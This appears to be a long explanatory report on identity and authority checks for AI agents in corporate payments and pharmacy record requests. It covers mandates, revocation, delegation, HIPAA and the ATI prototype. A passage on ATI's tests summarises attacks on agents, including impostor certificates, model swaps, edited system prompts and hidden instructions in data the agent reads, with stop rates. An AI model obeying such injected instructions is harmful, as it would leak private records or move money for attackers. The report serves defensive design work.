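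Activant Capital's *Agentic Procurement* (2026) counts identity among the problems that large companies have already solved, through single sign-on and rules about who may approve what, but PYMNTS says the infrastructure for verifying agents does not yet exist at scale. Activant Capital's argument holds for a company's own staff and agents. It doesn't help the refrigerator distributor, which cannot check the hotel chain's sign-on system to see whether an agent belongs to the chain. Activant Capital also finds that the market still lacks a true seller's agent, one that answers a buyer's agent with a counteroffer. Keelvar's automated bidders come close, but only for prices that a formula can produce.

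Freight may be the first trade to need identity checks between strangers. It is among the areas where Holland sees automated bidding growing fastest, and it already has a serious problem with impostors. Transport Topics' *Trucking Firms Face AI-Enabled Fraud Schemes* describes a shift from plain cargo theft to fraud in which criminals use AI to assume trusted identities and move goods under false pretences. TQL, one of North America's largest logistics providers, has seen a rise in falsified shipment documents, altered insurance certificates and edited photos of equipment and cargo. A buying agent that accepted such documents as proof of identity would hand the load to the forger.

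## Company agents pay invoices and exchange currency

The first companies to let agents move money have mostly tested them with partners they already knew. Two such tests became public in autumn 2026. In one, an agent for Hyundai Card, Hyundai Motor Group's credit card company, sent a currency exchange request to an agent at Kinexys, J.P. Morgan's blockchain unit. In the other, which Visa runs with the payment software firms BILL and Billtrust, agents pay invoices that a buyer has already approved.

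These agents have a simpler job than Meridian's buying agent, because they don't have to choose a supplier or bargain over the price. But they can send money out of a company's account, and a mistake may be hard to undo.

### A currency trade under a signed mandate

*Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (Daly, 2026) describes the currency test. Hyundai Card's agent manages a euro account in Frankfurt with deposits on the Kinexys blockchain. Hyundai Card has signed a digital mandate for the agent and keeps control of it. When the account needs more euros, the agent asks the Kinexys agent for a currency trade.

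Kinexys verifies the agent's identity and authority, then compares the request with the mandate. The Kinexys agent can then execute the trade, pass it to a person for review, or refuse it.

Rizhok (2026), in *JPMorgan тестує фінансові операції між ШІ-агентами без участі людей*, gives the example of an agent that may transfer up to $5 million, where the system automatically rejects anything larger. Ordinary software can apply that rule, but it is harder to decide how to handle an agent that requests $4.9 million three times in one morning. Each request is within the limit, though together they total $14.7 million. A person will see the third request only if someone has written a rule about daily totals or unusual patterns.

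The test was a proof of concept with simulated trades between fictional overseas subsidiaries (홍, 2026, *AI 혁신 '룰 메이커' 정태영⋯현대카드, 차세대 금융거래 기술 잇단 검증*). When one subsidiary's balance fell below a set level, the other exchanged enough currency to cover the shortfall and sent it, without anyone having to check the balance or order the transfer.

Hyundai Card wrote the scenario and designed the limits on the agents' authority. Kinexys built both the agents and the checks on identity and transactions, so the test provides little evidence of how a bank would recognise an agent somebody else built.

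It also paired one client agent with one bank agent. Wee Kee Toh of Kinexys told Daly that later phases will explore one agent dealing with many. Rizhok reports that the companies plan wider tests in the first half of 2027 to see whether agents can agree on terms and make payments by themselves. The companies have not set a date for a commercial launch. Toh considers responsibility and rules of control the main difficulty.

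### Paying an approved invoice

A business that approves invoices in its accounting software may still have to send an employee to several supplier websites to pay them, as PYMNTS's *AI Agents Start Paying Invoices Inside Supplier Portals* (2026) points out. The Visa pilot gives this chore to an agent. Bramwell (2026), in *BILL Payment Agent Completes Approved Invoice Payments in First Live Supplier-Portal Pilot*, reports that the three companies describe it as the first live pilot of its kind. BILL serves the buyer, and Billtrust serves the supplier. A payment goes through four steps:

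1. The buyer approves the invoice. Radar Digital's *Visa, BILL and Billtrust test payments with AI agents* (2026) confirms that this decision stays with the buyer.
2. The agent starts the payment in the supplier's online portal.
3. Billtrust uses Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol to recognise and authenticate the agent.
4. BILL completes the payment with a tokenised credential, which stands in for the real payment details.

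The tokenised credential replaces a shared login, which removes the password problem NIST warned about. According to Business Standard's *Visa teams up with billing firms to enable AI-driven invoice payments* (2026), no person authenticates the payment itself. The last human decision is therefore the approval in the first step.

The Trusted Agent Protocol lets a company distinguish a legitimate agent from other automated traffic. Visa introduced it in October 2025 with Cloudflare, Microsoft, Shopify, Stripe and Worldpay. It addresses a problem that fraud departments have created over many years by building filters that treat an agent's routine behavior as suspicious. Lev Brodsky of the payment firm FinteqHub gave Daly the example of a purchase at 3 a.m. from a cloud server, with no sign of a person using the website.

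Authenticating an agent doesn't verify the invoice, so an authenticated agent with proper authority will pay a forger if a clerk approves the forged invoice. Visa announced a separate service for checking that a supplier is legitimate. FinWave Japan's *Visa、法人決済自動化に向けた3つの新機能を発表 AI分析や不正対策・自動決済実証を推進* (2026) describes it as a pilot, with general release planned for 2027. Another new service lets a company restrict payments by amount or region.

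Visa's *AI agents and security* calls for more than recognizing an agent. It also calls for confirming that the agent has the correct request and the proper permissions, and that it acts for a legitimate, verified business. An approved invoice makes this fairly easy because it names one payee, one amount and one debt. The currency agent has a wider mandate because it decides when to trade and how much to ask for.

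| | Hyundai Card and Kinexys | Visa, BILL and Billtrust |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Proof of concept with simulated trades | Live pilot |
| What the receiving side checks | The agent's identity and authority, and whether the request fits the mandate | The agent's identity and authority |
| What the companies arranged beforehand | The account, the signed mandate and its limits | The approved invoice, the two platforms and the use of Visa's protocol |
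| Where a person decides | When Kinexys escalates a request | When the buyer approves the invoice |

In July 2026 Visa (2026) and the Chinese payment company Lianlian announced a live transaction with a wider task, in which an agent called LoopXPay found a product sample at a supplier and bought it. Visa's Agentic Directory, a service for trusted interactions between agents, supported the purchase. Buying one sample is a sensible place to start, but it puts very little money at risk.

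### From the company to the officer to the agent

"Know your agent" schemes verify an agent's identity and its authority to transact. The name is modeled on "know your customer", the checks that banks make on the people and companies they serve. Each pilot has such a scheme, but it covers only the companies that joined the pilot. The refrigerator distributor needs one that would also work for a hotel chain it has never dealt with.

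*Agentic AI in Payments* (2026) proposes a way to do this with a chain of credentials in which each one vouches for the next. It is a September working paper from the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), which oversees a worldwide system of identifiers for companies. The paper has contributors from outside firms and does not set out GLEIF's official position.

A legal entity identifier (LEI) is a code that identifies one organisation in a public register. Regulators around the world use LEIs. Because the codes are public, an impostor can copy one into a message. The verifiable LEI (vLEI) adds signed credentials, so a company can use its key to prove that the code belongs to it.

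A company needs a person or a system to sign for it. An Official Organizational Role credential shows that a named person holds a formal position at the company, such as treasury officer in GLEIF's example.

The officer issues the agent an Agent Mandate Credential, which identifies the agent and links it to the company. A second credential lists what the agent may do and within what limits, so the company can change a limit without giving the agent a new identity. GLEIF's paper isn't consistent about this split, however. Elsewhere it describes the Agent Mandate Credential itself as the document that defines the agent's authority.

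The payment provider checks that the mandate exists, is still valid and covers this payment. Software called a policy engine then decides whether the payment should go ahead under current conditions.

Suppose the hotel chain's finance chief authorises an agent to make currency sweeps, which move spare money from one account to another. Until 31 December, the agent may convert up to €200,000 worth of pounds into euros each day, but only between the chain's own accounts. One morning it asks a bank to convert €150,000 worth of pounds.

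The bank first checks the agent's signature. It then checks that the finance chief signed the mandate, that the role credential links the chief to the hotel chain, and that the vLEI links the hotel chain to its entry in the register. It also checks that nobody has revoked any of these credentials. The request fits the mandate, so the bank converts the money.

In the afternoon the agent asks for another €80,000. The signatures are still valid and the amount is below the €200,000 limit, but the payment would bring the day's total to €230,000. A credential cannot track a running total, so the policy engine has to. GLEIF also assigns the policy engine checks that depend on when the payment is made, including checks against current sanctions lists and lists of excluded counterparties.

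GLEIF's plan adds checks before supplier payments. The agent's system compares the invoice with the purchase order and confirmation of delivery. It then prepares the payment, presents it with the credentials, and waits for the policy engine's decision. After settlement, it records a signed audit trail. These steps would catch some of the forged invoices that a clerk must spot in a pilot limited to approved invoices.

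Many companies also require one person to prepare a large payment and another to approve it. GLEIF therefore wants credentials to support several signatures. Otherwise, a single officer could use an agent's mandate to do something that the company's rules forbid that officer to do alone.

| Part | Status |
|---|---|
| LEI and public register | In use |
| vLEI and role credentials | In use |
| Agent Mandate Credential | Proposed |
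| Linked credential with the agent's functions and limits | Proposed |
| Supplier-payment and treasury pilot built on them | A concept |

With the whole chain in place, the distributor could connect an order for refrigerators to the real hotel chain even if the two companies had never dealt with each other. It would have to trust GLEIF's system for the company's identity and the hotel chain for the agent's authority. It would still need to check the hotel chain's credit and the delivery address.

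### Ten minutes after the mandate is withdrawn

A bank that reuses a stored copy of a mandate's revocation status, a practice engineers call caching, can act on old information.

Take an illustrative agent that makes 6 payments a minute of $5,000 each. The bank caches its mandate's status for 10 minutes. The company discovers that a thief controls the agent and withdraws the mandate just after the bank has checked it. Until the next check, the bank continues to accept payments:

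10 minutes × 6 payments a minute × $5,000 = $300,000

This is the maximum for these figures. If the withdrawal is equally likely to fall at any point between two checks, the average is half that, $150,000. A delay in publishing the withdrawal raises both amounts. If the registry takes another 60 seconds to publish it, as an early version of Hood's draft allowed for merchants, the maximum rises to $330,000.

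Revocation also doesn't recover money already sent. In a separate test that 홍 describes, Hyundai Motor's US company converted $20,000 into a stablecoin, a digital token with a steady value, and sent it to the Mexican company, which converted it back into dollars. The whole process took seven minutes on average. A thief could finish such a transfer before the bank's answer expired after ten minutes.

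GLEIF requires a mandate to be revocable in real time. It also wants trust schemes to keep costs down, since companies will not adopt a control that costs more than it saves. These aims conflict if every check of a mandate's status costs money.

If the agent works eight hours a day, 250 days a year, it makes 720,000 payments a year. Checking every 10 minutes requires 12,000 checks a year, and checking before every payment requires 708,000 more. At a hypothetical price of one cent each, the extra checks cost $7,080 a year. If a thief exploits the delay once a year, the extra checks prevent an average loss of $150,000 a year and are worth buying at any price below about 21 cents each. If such a theft happens only once in ten years, they are worth buying below about 2 cents each.

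It would make little sense to check the mandate for every small payment. GLEIF describes a future service in which an agent pays a registry or credit bureau for each query, instead of its company taking out a subscription. If each query costs 10 cents, a one-cent status check adds 10% to the bill. At 6 queries a minute, caching the result for ten minutes would put only $6 at risk.

So a fixed cache time is a poor rule. A bank could instead limit how much money an agent may move on a single status check. With a limit of $20,000, the agent in the example would need a new check after every fourth payment, or every 40 seconds. The maximum exposure would fall from $300,000 to $20,000, not counting any publishing delay. At one cent each, the checks would cost $1,800 a year. An agent that buys cheap data could go for days without a new check, though the bank would probably want a time limit too.

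### Who runs the policy engine

Someone has to enforce the €200,000 daily limit on the hotel chain's sweeps. GLEIF expects different organisations to supply the identity, authority, control and payment layers, but does not specify who should supply each one. In the Hyundai Card test, the client owned and managed the mandate, and Kinexys checked each request against it.

The bank is a good place for the last check because a thief who takes over the hotel chain's systems cannot switch off rules that run at the bank. The bank also already screens payments and can stop one before the money leaves.

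But a bank sees only the payments that pass through it. If the hotel chain uses three banks and each allows €200,000 a day, the agent can move €600,000 a day without exceeding any bank's limit. This is one reason that moving from one-to-one to one-to-many tests is a bigger step than it sounds.

The hotel chain could run the engine itself and keep one total for all three banks. Each bank would then have to rely on the chain's engine to confirm that a payment was within the limit, and a thief inside the chain's systems might control that engine too. An independent provider could keep the total instead, but that would add another company to pay and another service that can fail.

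The most practical arrangement is probably for the company to keep track of the overall total and for each bank to enforce a smaller ceiling of its own. With ceilings of €100,000, €50,000 and €50,000, the three banks together could never exceed €200,000. This is somewhat inconvenient, because the agent cannot convert €60,000 at the second bank even on a day when it has used nothing at the first.

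The company may also hesitate to show its bank the entire mandate, because a list of approved counterparties and limits reveals supplier relationships and treasury plans. GLEIF suggests using cryptographic proofs to show that a limit is high enough without revealing its value, similar to the technique that would let Meridian's agent keep its price ceiling secret. Such a proof works for a single payment, but someone would still have to keep track of the daily total.

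### When an agent hands work to other agents

A company may want several specialised agents to share its payment work. GLEIF cites an Amazon design in which separate agents handle compliance, compare payment routes, monitor operations and evaluate payment providers. If one agent is allowed to delegate part of its authority to another, the bank also has to check the second agent's mandate.

An agent can accidentally multiply its spending limit when it delegates. If the sweep agent, which has a €200,000 limit, creates four sub-agents and copies its mandate to each, they could move €800,000 in total. The agent could give each sub-agent a €50,000 limit, but one might reach its limit while the others still had room. Or all four could share the €200,000 limit, which again requires one system to track the total.

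A company could avoid these problems by banning sub-delegation. A ban would cause little trouble for an agent that pays approved invoices. It would be a nuisance in larger systems, where agents may exist for only one task and people would have to issue a credential for each. GLEIF proposes permitting sub-delegation within limits that the issuer writes into the mandate, and verifying those limits at each interaction.

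Revoking authority also becomes harder. When the hotel chain revokes the sweep agent's mandate, the four sub-agents should lose theirs, so a bank must check every credential in the delegation chain. If the finance chief resigns and the company revokes the role credential, a strict rule would make every agent the chief authorised stop paying that day. A looser rule could let agents continue for months on the authority of somebody who had left. The company could avoid both problems by having the new finance chief sign replacement mandates before the old credential ends.

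### How much confidence a mandate deserves

A bank also needs to judge how far to trust a mandate, and NIST's assurance levels don't grade that. Two mandates with equally valid signatures can deserve very different treatment. For example, one officer might sign a mandate that permits "treasury operations", while two officers might sign one that permits sweeps between two named accounts, up to a stated amount, for a month.

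Banks could use features of GLEIF's design to grade mandates. A mandate could score higher if its signer holds a verified role, several officers signed it, it names the counterparties and amounts, and it expires soon. But unless banks agree on one grading scale, the hotel chain will have to prepare for several.

People also disagree about who should issue an agent's credentials. A company could issue them itself, since it knows which agents it runs and what they may do. Or an outside issuer could provide them, much as trust service providers already issue digital certificates. This would give the bank a check independent of the company. GLEIF acknowledges that outside issuers would add friction, and thinks the benefits and drawbacks need more research.

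An outside issuer is more useful for verifying the company's identity than for confirming the agent's limits. It can check that the hotel chain exists and that the finance chief works there, but it would have to ask the chain whether the agent's daily limit should be €200,000 or €300,000. If an agent runs for only a few minutes, waiting for an outside issuer could also take longer than the job.

### Lock-in and the burden on small firms

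A company may find it hard to change provider if it can pay only through agents that its bank or card network recognises. PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce* (2026) argues that deciding what payment software may do is becoming the most valuable role in business payments. A card network that runs the directory of trusted agents could favour agents that use its own cards.

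PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase already blocks agents from shopping with card details that its customers have given them. This policy applies to consumers, but a bank could do the same for business accounts.

The bank has a reasonable defence, because an agent with a customer's full card details can do anything the card allows, and the bank cannot tell the agent from a thief. GLEIF also opposes sharing login details and other payment secrets with agents, partly because contracts for payment services often forbid it. These security concerns explain why a bank should demand a safe method, but not why that method should belong to the bank or a card network.

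GLEIF proposes an identifier that works on every platform. If the hotel chain's agent proves its authority through the chain's LEI, the chain can move to another bank without obtaining a new identity for the agent. GLEIF has an interest in this proposal because it would create more uses for the LEI. Companies would also depend on GLEIF instead of a card network, although a foundation that doesn't sell payments has less reason to favour one payment method.

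The digital wallets that the European Union is developing for businesses may offer a public alternative. GLEIF describes a February 2026 proposal to extend them to agents, made by WE BUILD, a consortium whose members include Bosch, Google Payments and Visa Europe. The proposal doesn't specify a design for agent credentials, so it won't help a company that wants its agents to pay invoices now.

Small firms have a further objection because fixed costs fall hardest on them. If a company's identifier, role credentials and their upkeep cost a hypothetical $500 a year, a firm that pays 20 invoices a month would spend about $2.08 per invoice. For the agent with 720,000 payments a year, the cost would be less than a tenth of a cent per payment. Small firms may not see much benefit either, since small businesses in a PYMNTS survey were more interested in using AI to track their bills than to pay them.

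Small firms can leave identity checks to a platform. In the Visa pilot, for example, a BILL customer benefits from checks that BILL, Billtrust and Visa have arranged. This is cheap and requires no expertise, but a firm that leaves BILL may have to set up its agent, tokenised credentials and supplier connections again.

A platform could reduce this problem by issuing mandates in an open format that customers can use on other platforms, but it would have little commercial reason to do so unless customers or regulators insisted. Large buyers are in the best position to insist, because they can threaten to leave before they have connected hundreds of suppliers. The small firms that need portability most will probably get it only if larger firms demand it first.

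## A clinic's agent asks a pharmacy for a patient's medicines

A pharmacy has to finish its checks before it answers, because one reply contains the patient's whole medicine list. A bank, by contrast, can limit how much money an agent moves between checks of its mandate.

This scenario is hypothetical and assumes US rules apply. At 11 p.m., a clinic's agent asks a pharmacy's agent for a list of medicines for Maria Garcia, born on 14 March 1961, who has an appointment with a Dr Lee at nine the next morning. The clinic wants the list because a doctor who doesn't know that a patient takes a blood thinner may prescribe something that causes a bleed.

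Parts of this already happen. Surescripts, a US health data network, has carried dispensing histories from pharmacies to clinics for years without AI agents. The clinic's record software sends a fixed query over the network, which has enrolled both the clinic and the pharmacy beforehand. For a related task, the US company Infinitus already sells AI agents that phone insurers on behalf of clinics and pharmacies to ask what a patient's plan covers.

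An agent could phone a pharmacy, but the pharmacist would have very little evidence of who was calling. A phone call carries no signature, and anyone can fake the caller ID. The pharmacist's best defence is to hang up and ring the clinic's published number, but at 11 p.m. that call would probably reach an answering machine.

### Which facts a signature can prove

The pharmacy has to establish five facts before it sends the list.

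| Fact | What a signature can prove | What remains the clinic's word |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic is a real clinic | A licensing body or similar issuer vouches for the clinic's key | Nothing, if the pharmacy trusts that issuer |
| The agent works for the clinic | The clinic signed a credential for the agent's key | That the agent is doing what the clinic set it up to do |
| Dr Lee is a clinician who is treating Garcia | An issuer vouches for Dr Lee's licence | That Dr Lee is treating Garcia |
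| The request concerns the right Maria Garcia | The clinic's agent sent exactly these details | That the details belong to the person with the appointment |
| The list is for treatment | The clinic's agent stated that purpose | That the statement is true |

The pharmacy can identify the clinic and link the agent to it with the same kinds of credential that work for the refrigerator distributor. Checking the treatment, patient and purpose is harder, because often only the clinic knows them.

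The pharmacy has some evidence of its own. If Dr Lee wrote three of the prescriptions in Garcia's file, the two probably have a treatment relationship. But a specialist who is about to meet Garcia for the first time won't appear in the file, and a first visit is when a doctor most needs the list. The pharmacy could also text Garcia to ask about the appointment. A reply would be better evidence than anything the clinic can sign, but Garcia has to be awake to send one.

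A name and date of birth don't always identify a single patient. Suppose a pharmacy chain has 1,000 patients called Maria Garcia, with birthdays spread evenly over 80 years, or about 29,200 days. The chance that any one of them shares a date of birth with at least one of the other 999 is about 3.4%, so name and date of birth would be ambiguous for about 34 of the 1,000. The pharmacy's agent should then ask for another detail, such as a phone number, which makes a language model that picks the closest match a bad tool for this step. The agent should not send back the possible matches for the clinic to choose from, because that would disclose other people's records.

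### What HIPAA requires of the pharmacy

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) is the main US law on the privacy of medical records. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) writes the HIPAA regulations, which bind "covered entities", including nearly all pharmacies and clinics.

The verification rule is 45 CFR 164.514(h), reproduced in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Regulations*. Before disclosing anything, a covered entity must "verify the identity of a person requesting protected health information" and that person's authority to have it, unless it already knows both. It must also obtain any document or statement that the regulations require for the disclosure.

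HIPAA counts a company as a person, so the requester here is the clinic. The rule does not explain how software can show that a clinic sent it. The exemption for known requesters also needs care, because a pharmacy may have dealt with the clinic for ten years and still know nothing about an agent using the clinic's name. An impostor would naturally choose a clinic that the pharmacy knows.

HHS says in *How may the HIPAA Privacy Rule’s requirements for verification of identity* that a covered entity can usually verify a requester orally or in writing, and that the rule generally sets no technical method. The regulation also lets a pharmacy rely on documents and statements that appear to meet the requirements, if doing so is reasonable in the circumstances. A pharmacist who has often spoken to the clinic's receptionist has good grounds to rely on that voice, but it is much less clear what grounds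 a pharmacy has for relying on an unfamiliar agent's statement that it works for the clinic.

A second rule, 45 CFR 164.312(d), applies to electronic records. D3Rx's *HIPAA Person or Entity Authentication (45 CFR 164.312(d))* describes it as a one-line standard requiring a covered entity to have procedures to verify that whoever seeks access is the person or entity claimed. The rule doesn't specify a technology. According to Health.mil's *Person or Entity Authentication For Information System Access* (2015), an organisation chooses the strength of the check by weighing business needs, cost and the sensitivity of the data. Two pharmacies could therefore both comply even if one requires a key locked in hardware and the other accepts much weaker proof of identity.

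Once the pharmacy knows who is asking, 45 CFR 164.506 permits it, without the patient's signed authorisation, to disclose records for another provider's treatment of that patient. The provision's wording is "may", so HIPAA itself does not oblige the pharmacy to answer the clinic.

A covered entity must limit most other disclosures to the minimum necessary, but section 164.502(b) exempts disclosures to a health care provider for treatment. The exemption is sensible because Dr Lee cannot say in advance which of Garcia's medicines will matter, and a pharmacy that guessed might leave out the one that reacts badly with tomorrow's prescription. But it also means that a requester can get the whole list by saying the request is for treatment, and companies on national record networks have already been accused of making that claim falsely.

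For some records, federal rules on substance use treatment and stricter state laws can require consent even when the purpose is treatment, so the pharmacy's software needs to identify which entries to hold back.

HHS published changes to the HIPAA Privacy Rule on 19 November 2026, and covered entities have until 19 July 2027 to comply. *HHS Finalizes HIPAA Privacy Rule Changes* (Hellman, 2026) explains that a covered entity may not impose unreasonable identity checks on people who request their own records, such as demanding a notarised form when something easier would do. That limit protects Garcia if she asks for the list herself, but it does not govern a request from the clinic.

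The changes also expressly permit disclosures to social services agencies and community organisations that help to coordinate one person's care. Those disclosures remain subject to the minimum-necessary standard. Under the changes as Hellman describes them, the pharmacy could receive requests from bodies that no medical licensing board has on record, and their agents would be harder to check than the clinic's.

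### SMART Backend Services and UDAP

US health software increasingly exchanges data through FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard that defines a format for each kind of record, including one for a dispensed medicine. SMART Backend Services is a method by which a program with no person at the keyboard authenticates itself to a FHIR server. It predates AI agents and works the same way whether or not the program contains a language model:

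1. The clinic registers its software with the pharmacy beforehand and supplies a public key, or a web address where it publishes its keys. The pharmacy decides which data the software may request.
2. When the software needs data, it signs a short statement with its private key. The statement contains the software's registered name, the address of the pharmacy's server, a unique number, and an expiry time no more than five minutes away.
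3. The pharmacy's server verifies the signature with the registered key and rejects a number it has seen before.
4. The server issues an access token, which by recommendation lasts no more than five minutes.
5. The software presents the token with its query.

The private key never leaves the clinic, so this is much safer than a password. But the access token is still normally a bearer token, which anyone who holds it can use, and its permissions usually cover one type of record for every patient the software may ask about. Someone who stole a token and sent 20 queries a second could request the medicine lists of 6,000 patients in five minutes. The pharmacy could guard against this by tying the token to a key and limiting how many patients the clinic may look up in an hour.

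SMART Backend Services also depends on the first step, in which people at the two companies deal with each other. If 500 clinics each wanted to query 50 pharmacy chains, they would need 25,000 registrations.

UDAP (Unified Data Access Profiles) uses certificates to remove most of that work. The clinic obtains a certificate from an authority that a community of health organisations has agreed to trust. Its software then sends the pharmacy a signed registration request with the certificate attached. The pharmacy's server checks that the certificate leads back to the trusted authority, that nobody has revoked it, and that the name in it matches the name in the request. It can then register the software without a person's help. The 500 clinics and 50 chains would need 550 certificates in total.

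The US guide to using UDAP with FHIR also adds fields to each token request. The software must state the organisation and the purpose of use. If it acts for a particular person, it can add that person's name, role and National Provider Identifier (NPI), the number that US clinicians use for billing. The request can therefore include both Dr Lee and "treatment". This improves on a bare SMART request because the pharmacy can write rules about these details and hold the clinic to its statement later. But including them doesn't prove they are true, and anyone can look up Dr Lee's NPI because NPIs are public.

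### A request under Agent Trust Infrastructure

Neither method covers what the agent is running, a gap that Lin and colleagues tried to close with zero-knowledge proofs. Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, compare the agent's setup with an approved version instead. Their design is a prototype that they tested on simulated universities, and the code is open source. With a clinic and a pharmacy in place of the universities, a request would go as follows:

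1. The clinic and the pharmacy each run a certificate authority for their own agents. They exchange the public keys of these authorities and share nothing else.
2. The clinic's authority issues its agent a certificate. This contains an identifier computed from the agent's public key, the clinic's name, the agent's role, the issuer, the dates of validity and a signature.
3. The agent signs its request and attaches the certificate.
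4. The pharmacy's monitor, which is ordinary software outside the language model, checks the signature and the certificate. The clinic's own authority must have issued the certificate, it must not have expired, and the pharmacy must not have revoked the clinic.
5. The monitor carries out attestation, which means comparing an agent's model, tools and system prompt (its standing instructions) with the versions its owner approved.
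6. The pharmacy's agent looks up the list. The monitor checks each database call and lets the clinic read the pharmacy's records but never change them.
7. The pharmacy enters each permitted action in its own signed log. The clinic keeps a separate log of what its own agents do.

The clinic's authority can vouch only for the clinic's agents, so a criminal who broke into the authority could not create a false agent for another hospital. The criminal could still create any number of false agents for the clinic until the pharmacy heard about the break-in.

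The attestation step has two versions. In the version that Nguyen and Husain tested, the receiving organisation checks its own agent, so the pharmacy would confirm that nobody had tampered with the pharmacy's software. In the package they released, the clinic's authority can write the approved model, tools and a fingerprint of the system prompt into the agent's identity token. Every request must then carry a signed report of what the agent is currently running, which the pharmacy compares with the token. This second version lets the pharmacy check the clinic's agent, but the report comes from the clinic's own computer, so an intruder who controls that computer can falsify it.

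Attestation would also lock out some legitimate agents, such as one whose clinic corrected a typing error in its system prompt but forgot to issue a new token. And the pharmacy could tell only that the clinic had approved the prompt, not whether the prompt was good.

ATI's read-only rule suits a medicine list well. Sending a prescription would count as a write, but prescriptions are sent by another route anyway. ATI's one-record limit would need changing. In the simulation, a sensitive office refuses any query that returns more than one record, to prevent bulk exports. If Garcia has collected 14 prescriptions and each is a separate record, that rule would block her list, so the pharmacy would need to limit each query to one patient instead.

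The certificate has no fields about the patient or the purpose of the request. ATI can confirm that the clinic's genuine agent is asking, but it would also let that agent fetch the medicines of a celebrity who had never visited the clinic.

### What the tests measured

The simulation had eight universities, each with five agents, though the security tests used only two of the universities. Nguyen and Husain ran 14 kinds of attack, most of them 75 times each: three attempts at each of five wordings on five language models. A panel of five models judged whether each attempt had been stopped. These are the results that bear most on a pharmacy:

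| Attack | Stopped with no defences | Stopped with all the blocking checks |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider without credentials asks for a student's grades | 20% | 100% |
| An impostor presents a certificate that does not verify | 53% | 100% |
| A caller presents an expired certificate | 54% | 100% |
| Someone swaps the agent's model for another | 0% | 100% |
| Someone edits the agent's system prompt | 27% | 100% |
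| One organisation tells another to change its records | 15% | 71% |
| Data that the agent reads contains a hidden instruction | 51% | 52% |
| One request combines private data from two offices | 31% | 32% |

The share of attacks stopped rose from 43% to 84% across all 14 attacks, though some of those figures are inferred from how the checks work. For the 11 attacks that Nguyen and Husain ran in every configuration, it rose from 40% to 80%. Ordinary tasks succeeded about as often with the checks (92%) as without them (91%). The checks took about 174 microseconds per request, which is negligible compared with the seconds that a language model takes.

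With no defences, an attack failed only when the language model refused it. Two models never stopped the hidden instruction, and another stopped it 93% of the time. The models included GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, which are small and old by late-2026 standards, so newer ones would probably refuse more attacks. The 100% results should hold for any model, since ordinary code rejects the request before it reaches the model.

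The tests are weaker evidence about two real companies. All eight universities ran inside one program on one computer, and no signature crossed a network. The software checked a request's certificate only once, when the request first entered the system. When one university's agent then contacted another's, the only entry check was whether the second university had revoked the first. The experiment therefore did not test the step that matters most to the pharmacy, checking a stranger's certificate as it arrives, although the design includes it. The experiment also did not use the released package.

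The logs have weaknesses too. The software detects changed entries but misses entries deleted from the end. The universities also all wrote to one shared log, although the design calls for one each. Nguyen and Husain warn that certificates and logs can reveal which organisations deal with each other, and say that sensitive records would need more privacy controls. This is serious in health care, because a log entry showing that an HIV clinic asked about Garcia reveals something about Garcia even if it omits the list of medicines.

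### Two ways to be wrong

If the pharmacy sends Garcia's list of medicines to an impostor, the list can reveal a pregnancy, a psychiatric illness or an addiction, any of which a blackmailer or an abusive former partner could use. HIPAA generally requires the pharmacy to tell Garcia within 60 days of discovering the breach. If a thief took the lists of 6,000 patients, the pharmacy would have to tell HHS and usually the local press as well.

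If the pharmacy refuses a genuine clinic's request, Dr Lee has to rely on Garcia's memory. That often works, but patients forget names and doses, especially those who take a dozen medicines.

When impostors are rare, even a fairly accurate check will refuse far more real clinics than impostors. Suppose that 5 in every 1,000 requests are false, and that the pharmacy's checks stop 95% of the false ones but also reject 2% of the genuine ones, mostly for expired certificates and similar slips. Out of every 1,000 requests, the checks would refuse about 20 genuine ones and 5 false ones, so about four in five refusals would be mistakes. About one false request would get through for every 4,000 requests the pharmacy receives.

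So a failed check should lead to a second check rather than a final refusal. The pharmacy has ten hours before Garcia's appointment at nine, so it can hold the request, ring the clinic's published number when the phones open at eight, and then send the list. An emergency department asking about an unconscious patient can't wait that long, but someone there will answer the phone at 11 p.m., so a pharmacist can ring back within minutes. For such cases, the pharmacy's agent needs a way to wake a pharmacist.

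### Whether refusing an agent is information blocking

US law also restricts refusals. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 bars health care providers (defined to include pharmacies), developers of certified health software and health information networks from information blocking, which roughly means interfering unreasonably with the access, exchange or use of electronic health information.

According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), a practice is information blocking if it is likely to interfere with appropriate access, no law requires it, no exception covers it, and the organisation has the requisite knowledge. For a provider, that means knowing that the practice is unreasonable. A pharmacy that turns the clinic away because a certificate has expired is very unlikely to meet this test. A pharmacy that refuses every AI agent on principle, even after the clinic has shown that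 its credentials are valid, would be more likely to meet it.

One of the exceptions, the Privacy Exception, can protect a pharmacy that refuses a request because the requester hasn't met a condition set by a privacy law, such as HIPAA's verification rule. The pharmacy would need to apply a policy consistently or document its reasons case by case. It could hardly defend demanding a hardware key from an independent clinic while accepting a password from a hospital group that owns a share in the pharmacy.

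In December 2025 HHS's health technology office, ONC (then called ASTP/ONC), proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would have addressed AI agents by name. According to the office's fact sheet, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, the rule would have added language to the definitions of "access" and "use" to emphasise that they include automated means. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* quotes the key phrase: "including, without limitation, autonomous AI systems."

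That change is not in force. ONC released the final HTI-5 rule on 26 October 2026. Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, reports that it removes 14 of the 60 requirements for certifying health software, rather than the 34 proposed, and delays the decisions on information blocking. The rule itself, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (ONC, 2026), amends parts 170 and 172 of the federal regulations on public welfare, and the information-blocking definitions are in part 171. The EHR Association (2026), the trade group for makers of health record software, welcomed the delay and said that ONC wanted time for further consideration.

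The delay leaves room for clinics and pharmacies to disagree about whether the existing definitions cover AI agents. A pharmacy could argue that ONC would have had no need to propose new words if they did. A clinic could answer that the new words only emphasise what the definitions already include. The clinic has the better argument, because the existing definitions don't mention a human reader, and software has fetched health records without one for years. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) notes that ONC had also recently issued guidance on access by automated technologies. To be safe, a pharmacy should refuse any requester it cannot verify, whether a person or software, but should not refuse agents simply because they are agents.

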